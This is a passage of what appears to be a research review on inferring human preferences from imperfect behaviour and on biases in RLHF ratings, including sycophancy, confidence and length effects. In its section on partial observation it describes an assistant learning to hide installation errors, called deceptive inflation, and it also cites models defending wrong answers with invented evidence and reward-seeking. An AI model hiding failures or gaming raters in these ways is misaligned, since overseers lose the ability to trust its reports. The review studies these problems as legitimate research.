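If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per visit shrinks towards zero. An observer can then simply assume that the café the person visited last is their favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's regret is at most f(T), the observer's regret from acting on this assumption is at most 1 + f(T).

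The observer still can't learn how the other cafés compare. A person who goes to café A every day has no regret whether A is the only good café or all the cafés are equally good. The observer can't tell these cases apart by watching more visits to A, which becomes a problem if A closes and the observer has to recommend somewhere else.

The other assumption is that people choose by the noisy-rational rule, using estimates of each café's reward that get closer to the truth over time. The full set of rewards can then be worked out from how often they visit each café:

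r(A) − r(B) ≈ (1/β) × log(visits to A / visits to B)

With β = 1, 60 visits to A and 30 to B imply that A is better by about 0.69 units. If the person learns quickly enough and keeps visiting every café, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many visits roughly halve it. However, the observer must know β, and the person's estimates must eventually become perfect. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* describes the second requirement as a poor model of bounded rationality.

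Both assumptions exclude lasting mistakes. A walker who never discovers that café A is open loses the same amount every day, so regret grows in proportion to T. The results are all theorems, with no tests on people or in simulations.

### Choosing situations that reveal a person's limits

Some situations, like the merge in the driving simulation, reveal little about a person. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose more revealing ones. In its task, a player sees a branching tree with hidden rewards and penalties. The player can reveal these values for one point each, then chooses a path from top to bottom.

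The simulated players looked one, two or three steps ahead and remembered either the last two or the last five values they had seen, which makes six types of player. The researchers scored each tree by how much it would be expected to reveal:

expected information gain = uncertainty before − average uncertainty after

When all six types are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is log 6, or about 1.79. With a two-level tree, the uncertainty fell by almost nothing because all six types behaved alike. With a five-level tree, it fell by about 1.40 on average, and the learner then identified the player's type in 88% of cases.

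Dubey and colleagues conclude that no single tree is best for everyone. For example, they report that the two-level tree identified every player who looked one step ahead and remembered two values. This result is almost certainly an artefact, because a learner that gave that answer for every player would be right about all players of that type and about one-sixth of players overall, which is exactly the two-level tree's overall accuracy.

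Calculating the information gain precisely takes many simulations, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate it. The network ranked the trees in the correct order, but so did a simple rule that preferred the largest tree. The network would be more useful for situations that differ in less obvious ways. As in the memory study, the players were simulated and their goal was known.

### What a learner must know beforehand

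The models differ in how much they infer and how much their designers have to supply.

| Work | What the learner infers | What it must know beforehand | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Preferences, beliefs and discounting | The map and the possible forms of discounting | Human judges of designed trips |
| Tan and colleagues | Goal and current plan | The possible goals, the rules and how people search | Simulations and two small human pilots |
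| Alanqary and colleagues | Intended goal, despite three kinds of mistake | The possible goals, the rules and the form of each mistake | Human observers of designed paths |
| Jacob and colleagues | Depth of search, and rewards in the mazes | How people search, and the goal in chess | Simulated mazes, human chess and colour games |
| Zhu and colleagues | Rate of forgetting and current memories | The goal, the map and how memories fade | Simulations |
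| *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* | The favourite option, or all the rewards | How people improve, and β to infer all the rewards | Theorems |
| Dubey and colleagues | Planning depth and memory | The goal, the task and the possible limits | Simulations |

Methods that need a known goal could still help when the goal is unknown. A learner could measure someone's memory or planning depth in a game, where the goal is known, then use the result to interpret their behaviour elsewhere. This would work only if the limit stayed the same, but a person who looks three moves ahead in chess may plan a holiday differently. When both the limit and the goal are unknown, an assumption about the form of the person's mistakes provides the outside information that Armstrong and Mindermann proved necessary.

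### Language models as models of people

Researchers can train a model on a large record of what people do instead of specifying each mistake. Language models are already trained on a great deal of human writing, but that doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that when the leading language models of the time predicted people's choices between gambles, the predictions were closer to the rational answer, the gamble with the higher expected value, than people's real choices were. Human writing may be part of the reason, since people also seem to overestimate how rational others are.

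A study of politeness found another kind of exaggeration in language models. People who want to be both honest and kind often say something indirect, such as that a friend's bad cake was "not amazing". In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose what a speaker would say in such situations, fitted a rational-speaker model to the answers, and compared the results with earlier results for people. Instructions to be informative or kind changed the language models' priorities in consistent ways, but more sharply than they changed people's.

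Training on human choices can improve predictions considerably. For *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments and described each experiment in words. They then trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict the choices and tested the resulting model, also called Centaur, on participants whose data they had held back.

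The researchers scored each model by its average log loss. The table converts these losses into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to a person's choice.

| Test | Centaur | Original language model | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar kind of task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
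| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. It also produced realistic behaviour when it simulated three experiments on its own. In one of these, it reproduced both the average and the variety of human strategies.

*Centaur* shows that a single model can learn many human habits without a list of biases. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts behaviour remarkably well, but raises theoretical concerns about the model, including whether it could serve as a unified theory of the mind. The more practical difficulty for goal inference is that accurate predictions don't reveal what people want, as experiments by Shah and colleagues showed.

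A learner could try to use Centaur as its human model by describing the same situation with different goals and checking which goal leads Centaur to best predict what the person did. This would work only if Centaur predicted accurately for each goal, including goals that participants in its training experiments were never given. Binz and colleagues report tests of how well Centaur predicts choices, but not of whether it can be used to infer unknown goals.

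### Mistakes about what other people know

None of the hand-built models includes omniscience errors. The people they model can be wrong about whether a restaurant is open or where an object is, but not about what someone else knows. Jacob and colleagues' model of speakers comes closest, because it allows some speakers to ignore how a listener might misunderstand them, but those speakers don't assume the listener knows anything in particular. Binz and colleagues deliberately left logical reasoning out of Centaur's training data, and its predictions for the logic test remained poor. They don't report testing it on problems like the password puzzles.

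Adding the error to a model is not difficult in principle. Take the employee who notices a fault in a machine and says nothing. Suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.8 that she cares about getting it repaired. If she thinks her manager doesn't know about the fault, she will report it with probability 0.9 if she cares and 0.1 if she doesn't. If she thinks the manager already knows, she will say nothing either way. Let q be the probability that she wrongly assumes the manager knows. The learner then calculates

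P(cares | silence) = 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9q) / [0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9q) + 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.1q)]

A learner that ignores the error sets q to zero and gets a probability of 0.31 that she cares, so it concludes that she probably doesn't. The probability rises to 0.49 with q = 0.13, the lowest rate in the password experiments, and to 0.70 with q = 0.5, the highest. Those rates come from puzzles and may not apply to workplaces, so the learner would do better to ask her whether she thinks the manager knows.

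## Which systematic errors enter the human ratings that train language models?

People who rate chatbot answers tend to miss factual errors when the answer sounds confident, and in some datasets they favour answers that agree with a mistaken user. They can also reward a system for work it only appeared to do. Many people score the same content very differently on different occasions, and in one dataset the less consistent raters judged content less harmful than the others did. Researchers know more about these errors than about how they affect models trained on the ratings.

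### One β for every rater and question

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the three usual stages of RLHF:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of prompts and good responses.
2. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which response they will prefer.
3. Developers train the language model to produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model of the first stage.

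The second stage assumes noisy rationality. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) write the standard assumption as the noisy-rational rule for two options, with the same β for every rater and question. Using a single β can distort the result even when raters make only random errors. Suppose that on both a cooking question and a medical question, one answer is one unit better than the other. Raters know about cooking, so their β is 2 and they pick the better recipe 88% of the time. They know little about medicine, so their β is 0.2 and they pick the better advice 55% of the time.

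A reward model with β fixed at 1 scores the better recipe 2 units above the worse one, and the better medical advice 0.2 units above the worse. The third stage then rewards good cooking advice ten times as strongly as good medical advice, although the raters care about both equally.

### Do raters have a preference to report?

The noisy-rational rule also assumes that raters have stable preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often untrue. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and often form a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

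Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for people who had scored similar content more than once. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted two scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
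| Pairs with conflicting scores | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own share of conflicting pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the greeting "Hello" three times, and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to much the same request in different words.

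The overall rates probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers matched PRISM pairs by prompt, and only 65 of the 136 conflicts involved identical responses. In the rest, the person may have had good reason to score the responses differently. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the remaining three, the two prompts were the same request in different words, and 29% of people's paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. That is a lot of inconsistency, but three pairs are too few to tell how common it is in general.

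Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM conflicts in which the prompt, response and chatbot were the same. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference, as with the greeting, and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four more looked like mistakes in doing the task, such as a score of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt. The last seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view.

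The researchers assigned these labels using their own judgement. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which largely explains why all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in the first group.

### Inconsistent raters and lenient ratings

The harm scores in PluriHarms suggest that inconsistent raters differ systematically from consistent ones, so collecting more ratings would not average out the difference as it would random noise. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and across raters the correlation between inconsistency and harm scores was −0.65. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

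It is harder to say whose ratings are wrong. A rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may account for part of the correlation. A consistent rater can still be too strict. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain the whole 18.6%.

These results also do not show what happens to a trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. They also accept that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier than making the judgements survey researchers study, and that many choices between responses probably reflect stable preferences.

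They consider the objection that a richer statistical model could account for these problems, for instance by giving each rater a separate β and each question its own adjustment. They agree that such models exist, but reply that different failures need different treatment. A score with no preference behind it should be discarded, while a preference formed on the spot may still be informative if the wording stays fixed. They add that a standard noise model is poorly suited to errors that tend towards leniency.

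This reply works well against models that adjust only β. A β of zero describes the greeting scores adequately, because the choice then carries no information about the response, but no value of β can describe a bias in one direction. A model could include a separate leniency term for each rater, but the ratings alone wouldn't show whether some raters are too lenient or the others too strict. Telling these apart requires an assumption from outside the data, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved for behaviour in general.

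Leniency may also matter less when raters compare responses, since adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change which one ranks higher. It would still matter when one response refuses a request and the other complies, because a rater who sees little harm in the request will more often prefer the one that complies.

### Confidence

Raters may also respond to a feature that makes an answer seem better than it is. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of confidence by using hidden instructions to make language models answer either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of paid online workers marked the errors in each answer, and another scored its overall quality. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

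The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for the assertive answers. Factual errors also affected the quality scores much less than refusals to answer did. Assertiveness correlated with the quality scores at 0.68, but this is weaker evidence of bias, because good answers may tend to sound more confident.

Hosking and colleagues also offered preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B when their answers received the same quality score. The two models differed in many other ways, so RLHF may not be the reason.

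*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how people respond when an AI system expresses doubt. When the researchers added hedges to all the wrong statements and no others, people accepted 34% of the wrong statements instead of 59%, and their ratings of how likely those statements were to be correct fell by 17 points. When the system hedged according to its own uncertainty, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct statements, and the ratings for those statements dropped from about 82 to 59.

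Expressed confidence is reasonable evidence when the speaker is usually confident for good reason. But if a model were trained on ratings like these, it would earn a higher reward for a wrong answer without a hedge than for the same answer with one. It could therefore learn to leave out the warnings that help people reject its mistakes.

### Length

Length has a less consistent effect. In the comparisons analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen responses averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a study of automated judges in several languages, people's preference for longer responses varied by language. It was strongest in Hindi, where people judging relevance chose the longer response 85.6% of the time. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since a longer response can contain more relevant material.

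RLHF can greatly amplify a slight preference for longer answers in the ratings, according to earlier work cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Reward models can also acquire a bias that raters don't have. All the reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) had some length bias, but its direction varied. An older model favoured wordy answers. Some newer ones, whose developers had selected the training data to remove that preference, favoured short wrong answers over correct ones.

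### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a false claim. One common explanation is that raters prefer answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this on three sets of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to judge how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In checks on 398 examples, its judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched people's about 92% of the time.

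The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable response was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was preferred.

| Dataset | Who compared the responses | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
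| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

A good answer should agree with a valid claim, so much of this preference is not an error. In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. The clearest sign of bias is the +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, where users tended to favour responses that supported their mistaken moral claims. Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly the other way. Raters, questions and instructions all differed between the datasets, so the figures don't show which of these explains the contrast.

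Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that sensible ratings could also mislead a reward model. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will rightly favour agreement, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. It could then reward a chatbot for agreeing with users who are wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when raters' preferences produce a reward that favours agreement with a false claim. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the reward favours agreement on average exactly when this quantity is positive:

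average of log[P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correction preferred)]

Each pair in the average consists of one agreeing answer and one correction. Because the average uses logarithms, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer 60% of the time to each of nine clumsy corrections, but only 1% of the time to a tenth, excellent one. The average is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction even though raters usually prefer the agreeing answer in nine of the ten pairs.

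Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses received the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a language model write several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

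They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also compares the responses, since that person may share the mistake. The Chatbot Arena figure for mistaken moral claims is consistent with this. But across all claims, the lean towards agreement was slightly larger in HH-RLHF, so the conjecture still needs a direct test.

### Is sycophancy mainly the raters' fault?

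Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that much of language models' sycophancy appears before any training on preferences. They measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training, using three benchmarks. By the end of the first stage, when the models had learned only from text and example responses, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training.

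Preference training then raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the other five, the score fell or stayed the same. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of only about 0.3 points.

This is good evidence that preferences were not the main source of sycophancy in these models. It is weaker evidence about larger models, because these models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their developers also trained them directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

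This finding doesn't contradict Shapira and colleagues' result. If a reward favours agreement on a third of questions and correction on the rest, training on it can leave average sycophancy almost unchanged while increasing it on that third.

### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest another possible source of error, the rater's state of mind. Someone who has spent weeks reading distressing material might begin to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional reassurance. If s stands for the rater's state, the reward model learns from

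P(first preferred) = average over s of P(first preferred in state s)

Suppose rested raters prefer a warm response to a more useful one 40% of the time, and strained raters do so 70% of the time. If strained raters supply 40% of the comparisons, the warm response wins 52% of the total (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7), and the reward model scores it higher. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not correct this.

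This hypothesis comes with a plan for testing it, but there is not yet evidence that such shifts occur. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content. Much less is known about people who compare chatbot responses.

### Rewarding what the system seemed to do

Raters can also have sensible preferences and judge consistently, but be wrong about what they are judging. Lang and colleagues study raters who see only part of what an AI system does. They replace the value of each outcome in the standard formula with the value the rater expects, given what they saw:

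P(first preferred) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β × (expected value of first − expected value of second))]

In their main example, an assistant has to install CUDA, a program for running calculations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log of the work. If the installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or use a command that hides it. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could therefore mean that the assistant never tried to install it, or that it tried, failed and hid the error.

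Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6, no attempt 0, a visible failure −3 and a hidden failure −4. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried.

| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value expected by the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | 6 | Success | 6 |
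| Installation failed visibly | −3 | An error | −3 |
| Installation failed and the assistant hid it | −4 | Nothing about CUDA | 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.8 |

With β = 1, the rater prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 90% of the time. A rater who could see everything would do so only 27% of the time.

If half of all installations succeed, an assistant that reports its errors earns an average reward of 1.5. One that hides them earns 1.0 but appears to the rater to earn 2.6, so training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors. Training would stop teaching this only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 75% when a log didn't mention CUDA. In experiments with a simulated rater, Lang and colleagues found such a threshold where their theory predicted it.

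Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for earning better ratings by making the rater overestimate the results. Raters can also be too suspicious. If they assume that a short log means no work was done, an assistant may learn to produce a long log that the user doesn't want, to prove that it did the job. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They proved that if the log depends only on what happened, and the best-rated behaviour isn't actually the best, then the best-rated behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

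The proof assumes that raters are noisily rational and that only their beliefs can be wrong. Lang and colleagues call this optimistic, because real raters make other mistakes.

Showing raters everything would not always help. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, note that a rater may read an entire mathematical proof without being able to tell whether it is correct. They model a rating as

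rating = sum over features of (how far the rater believes the feature is present) × (how much the rater values it)

In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it. They wanted the hand to grasp the ball and believed it had, so they gave it a good rating. A learner that assumes the raters saw correctly will infer that they like the hand to be in front of the ball. A learner with an accurate model of their beliefs could instead infer that they like it to grasp the ball.

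A rater may also be wrong about what a system knows. For example, a user may assume that an assistant already knows about a deadline. If one response asks whether there is a deadline and another goes straight to a plan, a rater who makes the same assumption may find the question pointless and prefer the plan. The reward model then learns to penalise a useful question. The studies of ratings described here don't measure how often this happens.

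Evidence from real people suggests that training can exploit raters' limits. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. People approved of the models' answers more often, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

A model might even come to pursue high scores for their own sake, regardless of what its users want. This tendency is called reward-seeking, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures it by changing what a model believes.

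## Can biased feedback be corrected?

Developers can correct some biased feedback, but they need information that the ratings don't contain, such as a reliable way to spot the bias. They can give suspect judgments less weight, assume a different rule for how raters choose, or change how they train and question raters.

### Giving suspect judgments less weight

Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own β. A language model acting as a judge reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The reward model then uses

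β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

Here θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around that point. In the larger of two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β was almost 1 for a choice with D = 0.2 and about 0.002 for a choice with D = 0.6.

The estimate of β depends on which answer the rater chose. In a well-known puzzle, people read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who makes this mistake should get a low β, while one who avoids it should keep a high β. In the smaller experiment, a version that considered only whether the question was likely to cause bias did no better than a fixed β.

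The larger experiment used about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. Each had a known right answer and a biased one. The researchers simulated the raters by marking the biased answer as preferred a fixed number of times for every time they marked the right one. They then trained a language model on these labels and tested it on new questions.

| Biased labels for each sound label | Correct with fixed β | Correct with adjusted β |
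|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model chose the right answer 42.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The adjustment therefore helped a lot at three to one, but at five to one the result was only slightly better than guessing.

A short calculation shows why a fixed β failed at three to one, whether the researchers set it to 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. If a reward model fits a single question as well as it can, it scores the right answer higher only when

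sound labels × their β > biased labels × their β

If all the labels have the same β, three biased labels always outweigh one sound label. The sound label outweighs the three only if their β is less than a third of its own. With five biased labels, their β must be less than a fifth.

If every rater makes the same mistake, there are no sound labels, so any β above zero favours the wrong answer. Setting β to zero leaves the learner with no evidence. Lowering β can therefore discard a biased judgment, but it can't reveal what the rater actually prefers.

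Discarding judgments can also distort the inferred preference when some sound judgments remain. The rater described earlier values a short, correct answer one unit more than a long, wrong one, but chooses the long one 73% of the time. If the judge removed every choice of the long answer, the learner would see only choices of the short one and conclude that the rater overwhelmingly preferred it. A learner that modelled the effect of length could instead use all the choices.

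The method's success also depends heavily on the judge. At three to one, the labels for every training question pointed to the biased answer, so what the language model learned about right answers depended on the judge's scores. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find which biases the judge scored backwards, and reversed those scores. They also used questions with known answers to choose θ and k.

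For the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, the adjustment raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four biases it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. A developer with a judge this good could use it to rate the answers directly. A harder test would use real raters who have information the judge lacks, since the judge might misclassify their better-informed choices as biased.

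### Judging decisions by regret

Some apparent errors may come from a wrong assumption about how people judge. When raters compare two clips of behaviour, learners usually assume that they prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

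regret = value at the start − (reward during the clip + value at the end)

The value at any point is the total future reward from acting optimally from then on. The model still uses the noisy-rational rule, but applies it to the negative of regret.

One of their examples compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. With invented numbers, the calculation is:

| Clip | Value at start | Reward during clip | Value at end | Regret |
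|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives from safety into an unavoidable crash, but the clip ends just before impact | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes a likely crash with only a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Most people would presumably prefer the second clip. A learner that assumes they care about total reward would have to treat this preference as a mistake or infer that they like scrapes. The regret model explains their preference.

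Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people who had learned to play a game about a delivery van. The regret model assigned a typical probability of 57% to a person's choice (converted from log loss), compared with 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for guessing. The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few comparisons to learn from, though both models did well with many.

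Regret has a theoretical advantage too. Suppose a player in a game loses one point for each step taken before reaching a goal, so the player should hurry. If each step earned a point instead, the player should avoid the goal for as long as possible. For two clips of equal length, the total-reward model predicts the same preferences in both games because the extra points cancel out, while the regret model predicts different ones. Knox and colleagues proved that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to find a reward function with the same best plans as the true one.

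However, raters can judge by regret only if they recognise good decisions, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less realistic when raters lack expertise. A patient may know that a treatment failed without knowing whether the doctor made the best choice.

Researchers have since built on the regret model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines cases where people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward. The learner then mistakes a measure of how far each action falls short of the best one for the reward itself. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) describe contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method that uses the regret model to learn how to act without first inferring a reward. They point out that the regret and total-reward models hardly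 differ when raters judge a single chatbot response, so the choice between them matters more for tasks with many steps.

### What KTO does with loss aversion

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory, which describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In their 1992 experiments with gambles, the typical person valued a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88. Losing $100 therefore felt about 2.25 times as bad as gaining $100 felt good.

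Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, used this theory to design a training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. It needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each response, so raters don't have to compare two responses. A response's reward r is the logarithm of its probability under the language model being trained, divided by its probability under the starting model. Training maximises the average of

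- w₁ × logistic(c × (r − z)) for good responses
- w₂ × logistic(c × (z − r)) for bad responses

The reference point z is the average reward of the model's current responses, and the method estimates it roughly. The number c sets how quickly the value levels off, w₁ sets how much good responses count, and w₂ sets how much bad responses count.

KTO can represent loss aversion by giving bad examples a larger weight (w₂) than good ones (w₁), but both weights are 1 by default, so KTO in its usual form is not loss-averse. After allowing for unequal numbers of good and bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good examples 1 to 1.5 times as much weight as bad ones. They suggest giving bad examples more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

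For models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO nevertheless matched or beat direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On a set of mathematical word problems, one model scored 53.5% when trained with KTO and 40.0% when trained with DPO.

KTO makes responses that raters call good more likely, whatever the raters' reasons, so these results don't show that it corrects raters' biases. Because its value curve levels off, examples with extreme rewards have little effect. This can limit the damage from mislabelled examples, but the method may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

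Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that when raters disagree about two responses, KTO with equal weights shifts the model towards the majority's choice. DPO can leave the minority's choice more likely if the starting model strongly favoured it. Following the majority helps if the minority made random mistakes, but not if most raters share a bias towards long answers.

More recent work uses KTO for other purposes. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual, and *SLIME* (2026) describes KTO's two weights as a way to handle data with far fewer good examples than bad ones.

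### Training raters and rewording the question

Developers can also try to get raters to judge the way an algorithm assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the rules and rewards of a delivery game, then tried to get them to judge clips by total reward or by regret. They showed some participants the relevant figure for each clip and taught others, with practice and feedback, to work it out.

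For another group, the researchers changed only the question. Instead of the usual "Which path do you prefer?", they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgments by total reward, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgments by regret.

The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

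| Intervention | People per group | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figure | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then comparing clips from a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the figure works, but the developer must already know the reward they are trying to learn, so training is more practical. Training in regret did not carry over to the new game, perhaps because it was tiring. Participants trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained in total reward. There was also less room for improvement, because the control groups already tended to judge by regret.

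Rewording the question helped only with total reward. When the researchers repeated the test with random events added to the game, neither new wording produced a significant shift towards the rule it was meant to encourage. These estimates are uncertain because the 430 to 500 comparisons in each of the smaller groups came from only nine or ten people.

Even when people follow the intended rule, the reward function learned from their choices may be wrong. Participants trained to judge by total reward did so, but the learned reward functions often performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this partly to an ambiguity: adding the same number of points to every step leaves total-reward comparisons unchanged. Performance improved when they added 50 artificial comparisons chosen to address this ambiguity.

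This kind of training can change how raters use what they know, but it doesn't give them knowledge they lack. A rater who can't tell that a medical claim is false will still miss the error even when asked which answer "reflects better decision-making".

### Designing ratings like a survey

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is partly survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgments. They find that current practice falls short of that field's standards in four areas: whether the questions measure what developers intend, which population the raters represent, how developers combine the answers, and how they interpret them.

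Ghafouri and colleagues note that asking raters to choose the more helpful answer may not measure what developers intend, because one rater may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for practical steps. Each may be consistent, so asking the same question twice won't reveal the problem. Developers could ask raters what they took "helpful" to mean, or test whether different groups use the word differently. Repeating questions, varying the wording and changing the order of the answers can detect other problems. Adding an "I don't know" option can greatly change survey results.

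There may also be simple ways to improve how raters are trained. According to course slides from AAPOR (2026), a professional association of survey researchers, raters commonly receive written instructions but no feedback or chance to ask questions. They start work immediately, and quality checks come only after the data have been collected.

Better instructions also raise the question of whose values the ratings express. D'Alonzo and colleagues point out that developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, and filter out or merge the raters' disagreements. They also compare RLHF to content moderation, because RLHF directly determines what a system may produce. Raters may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who knew their answers would train a system sometimes set aside their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted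 it to follow.

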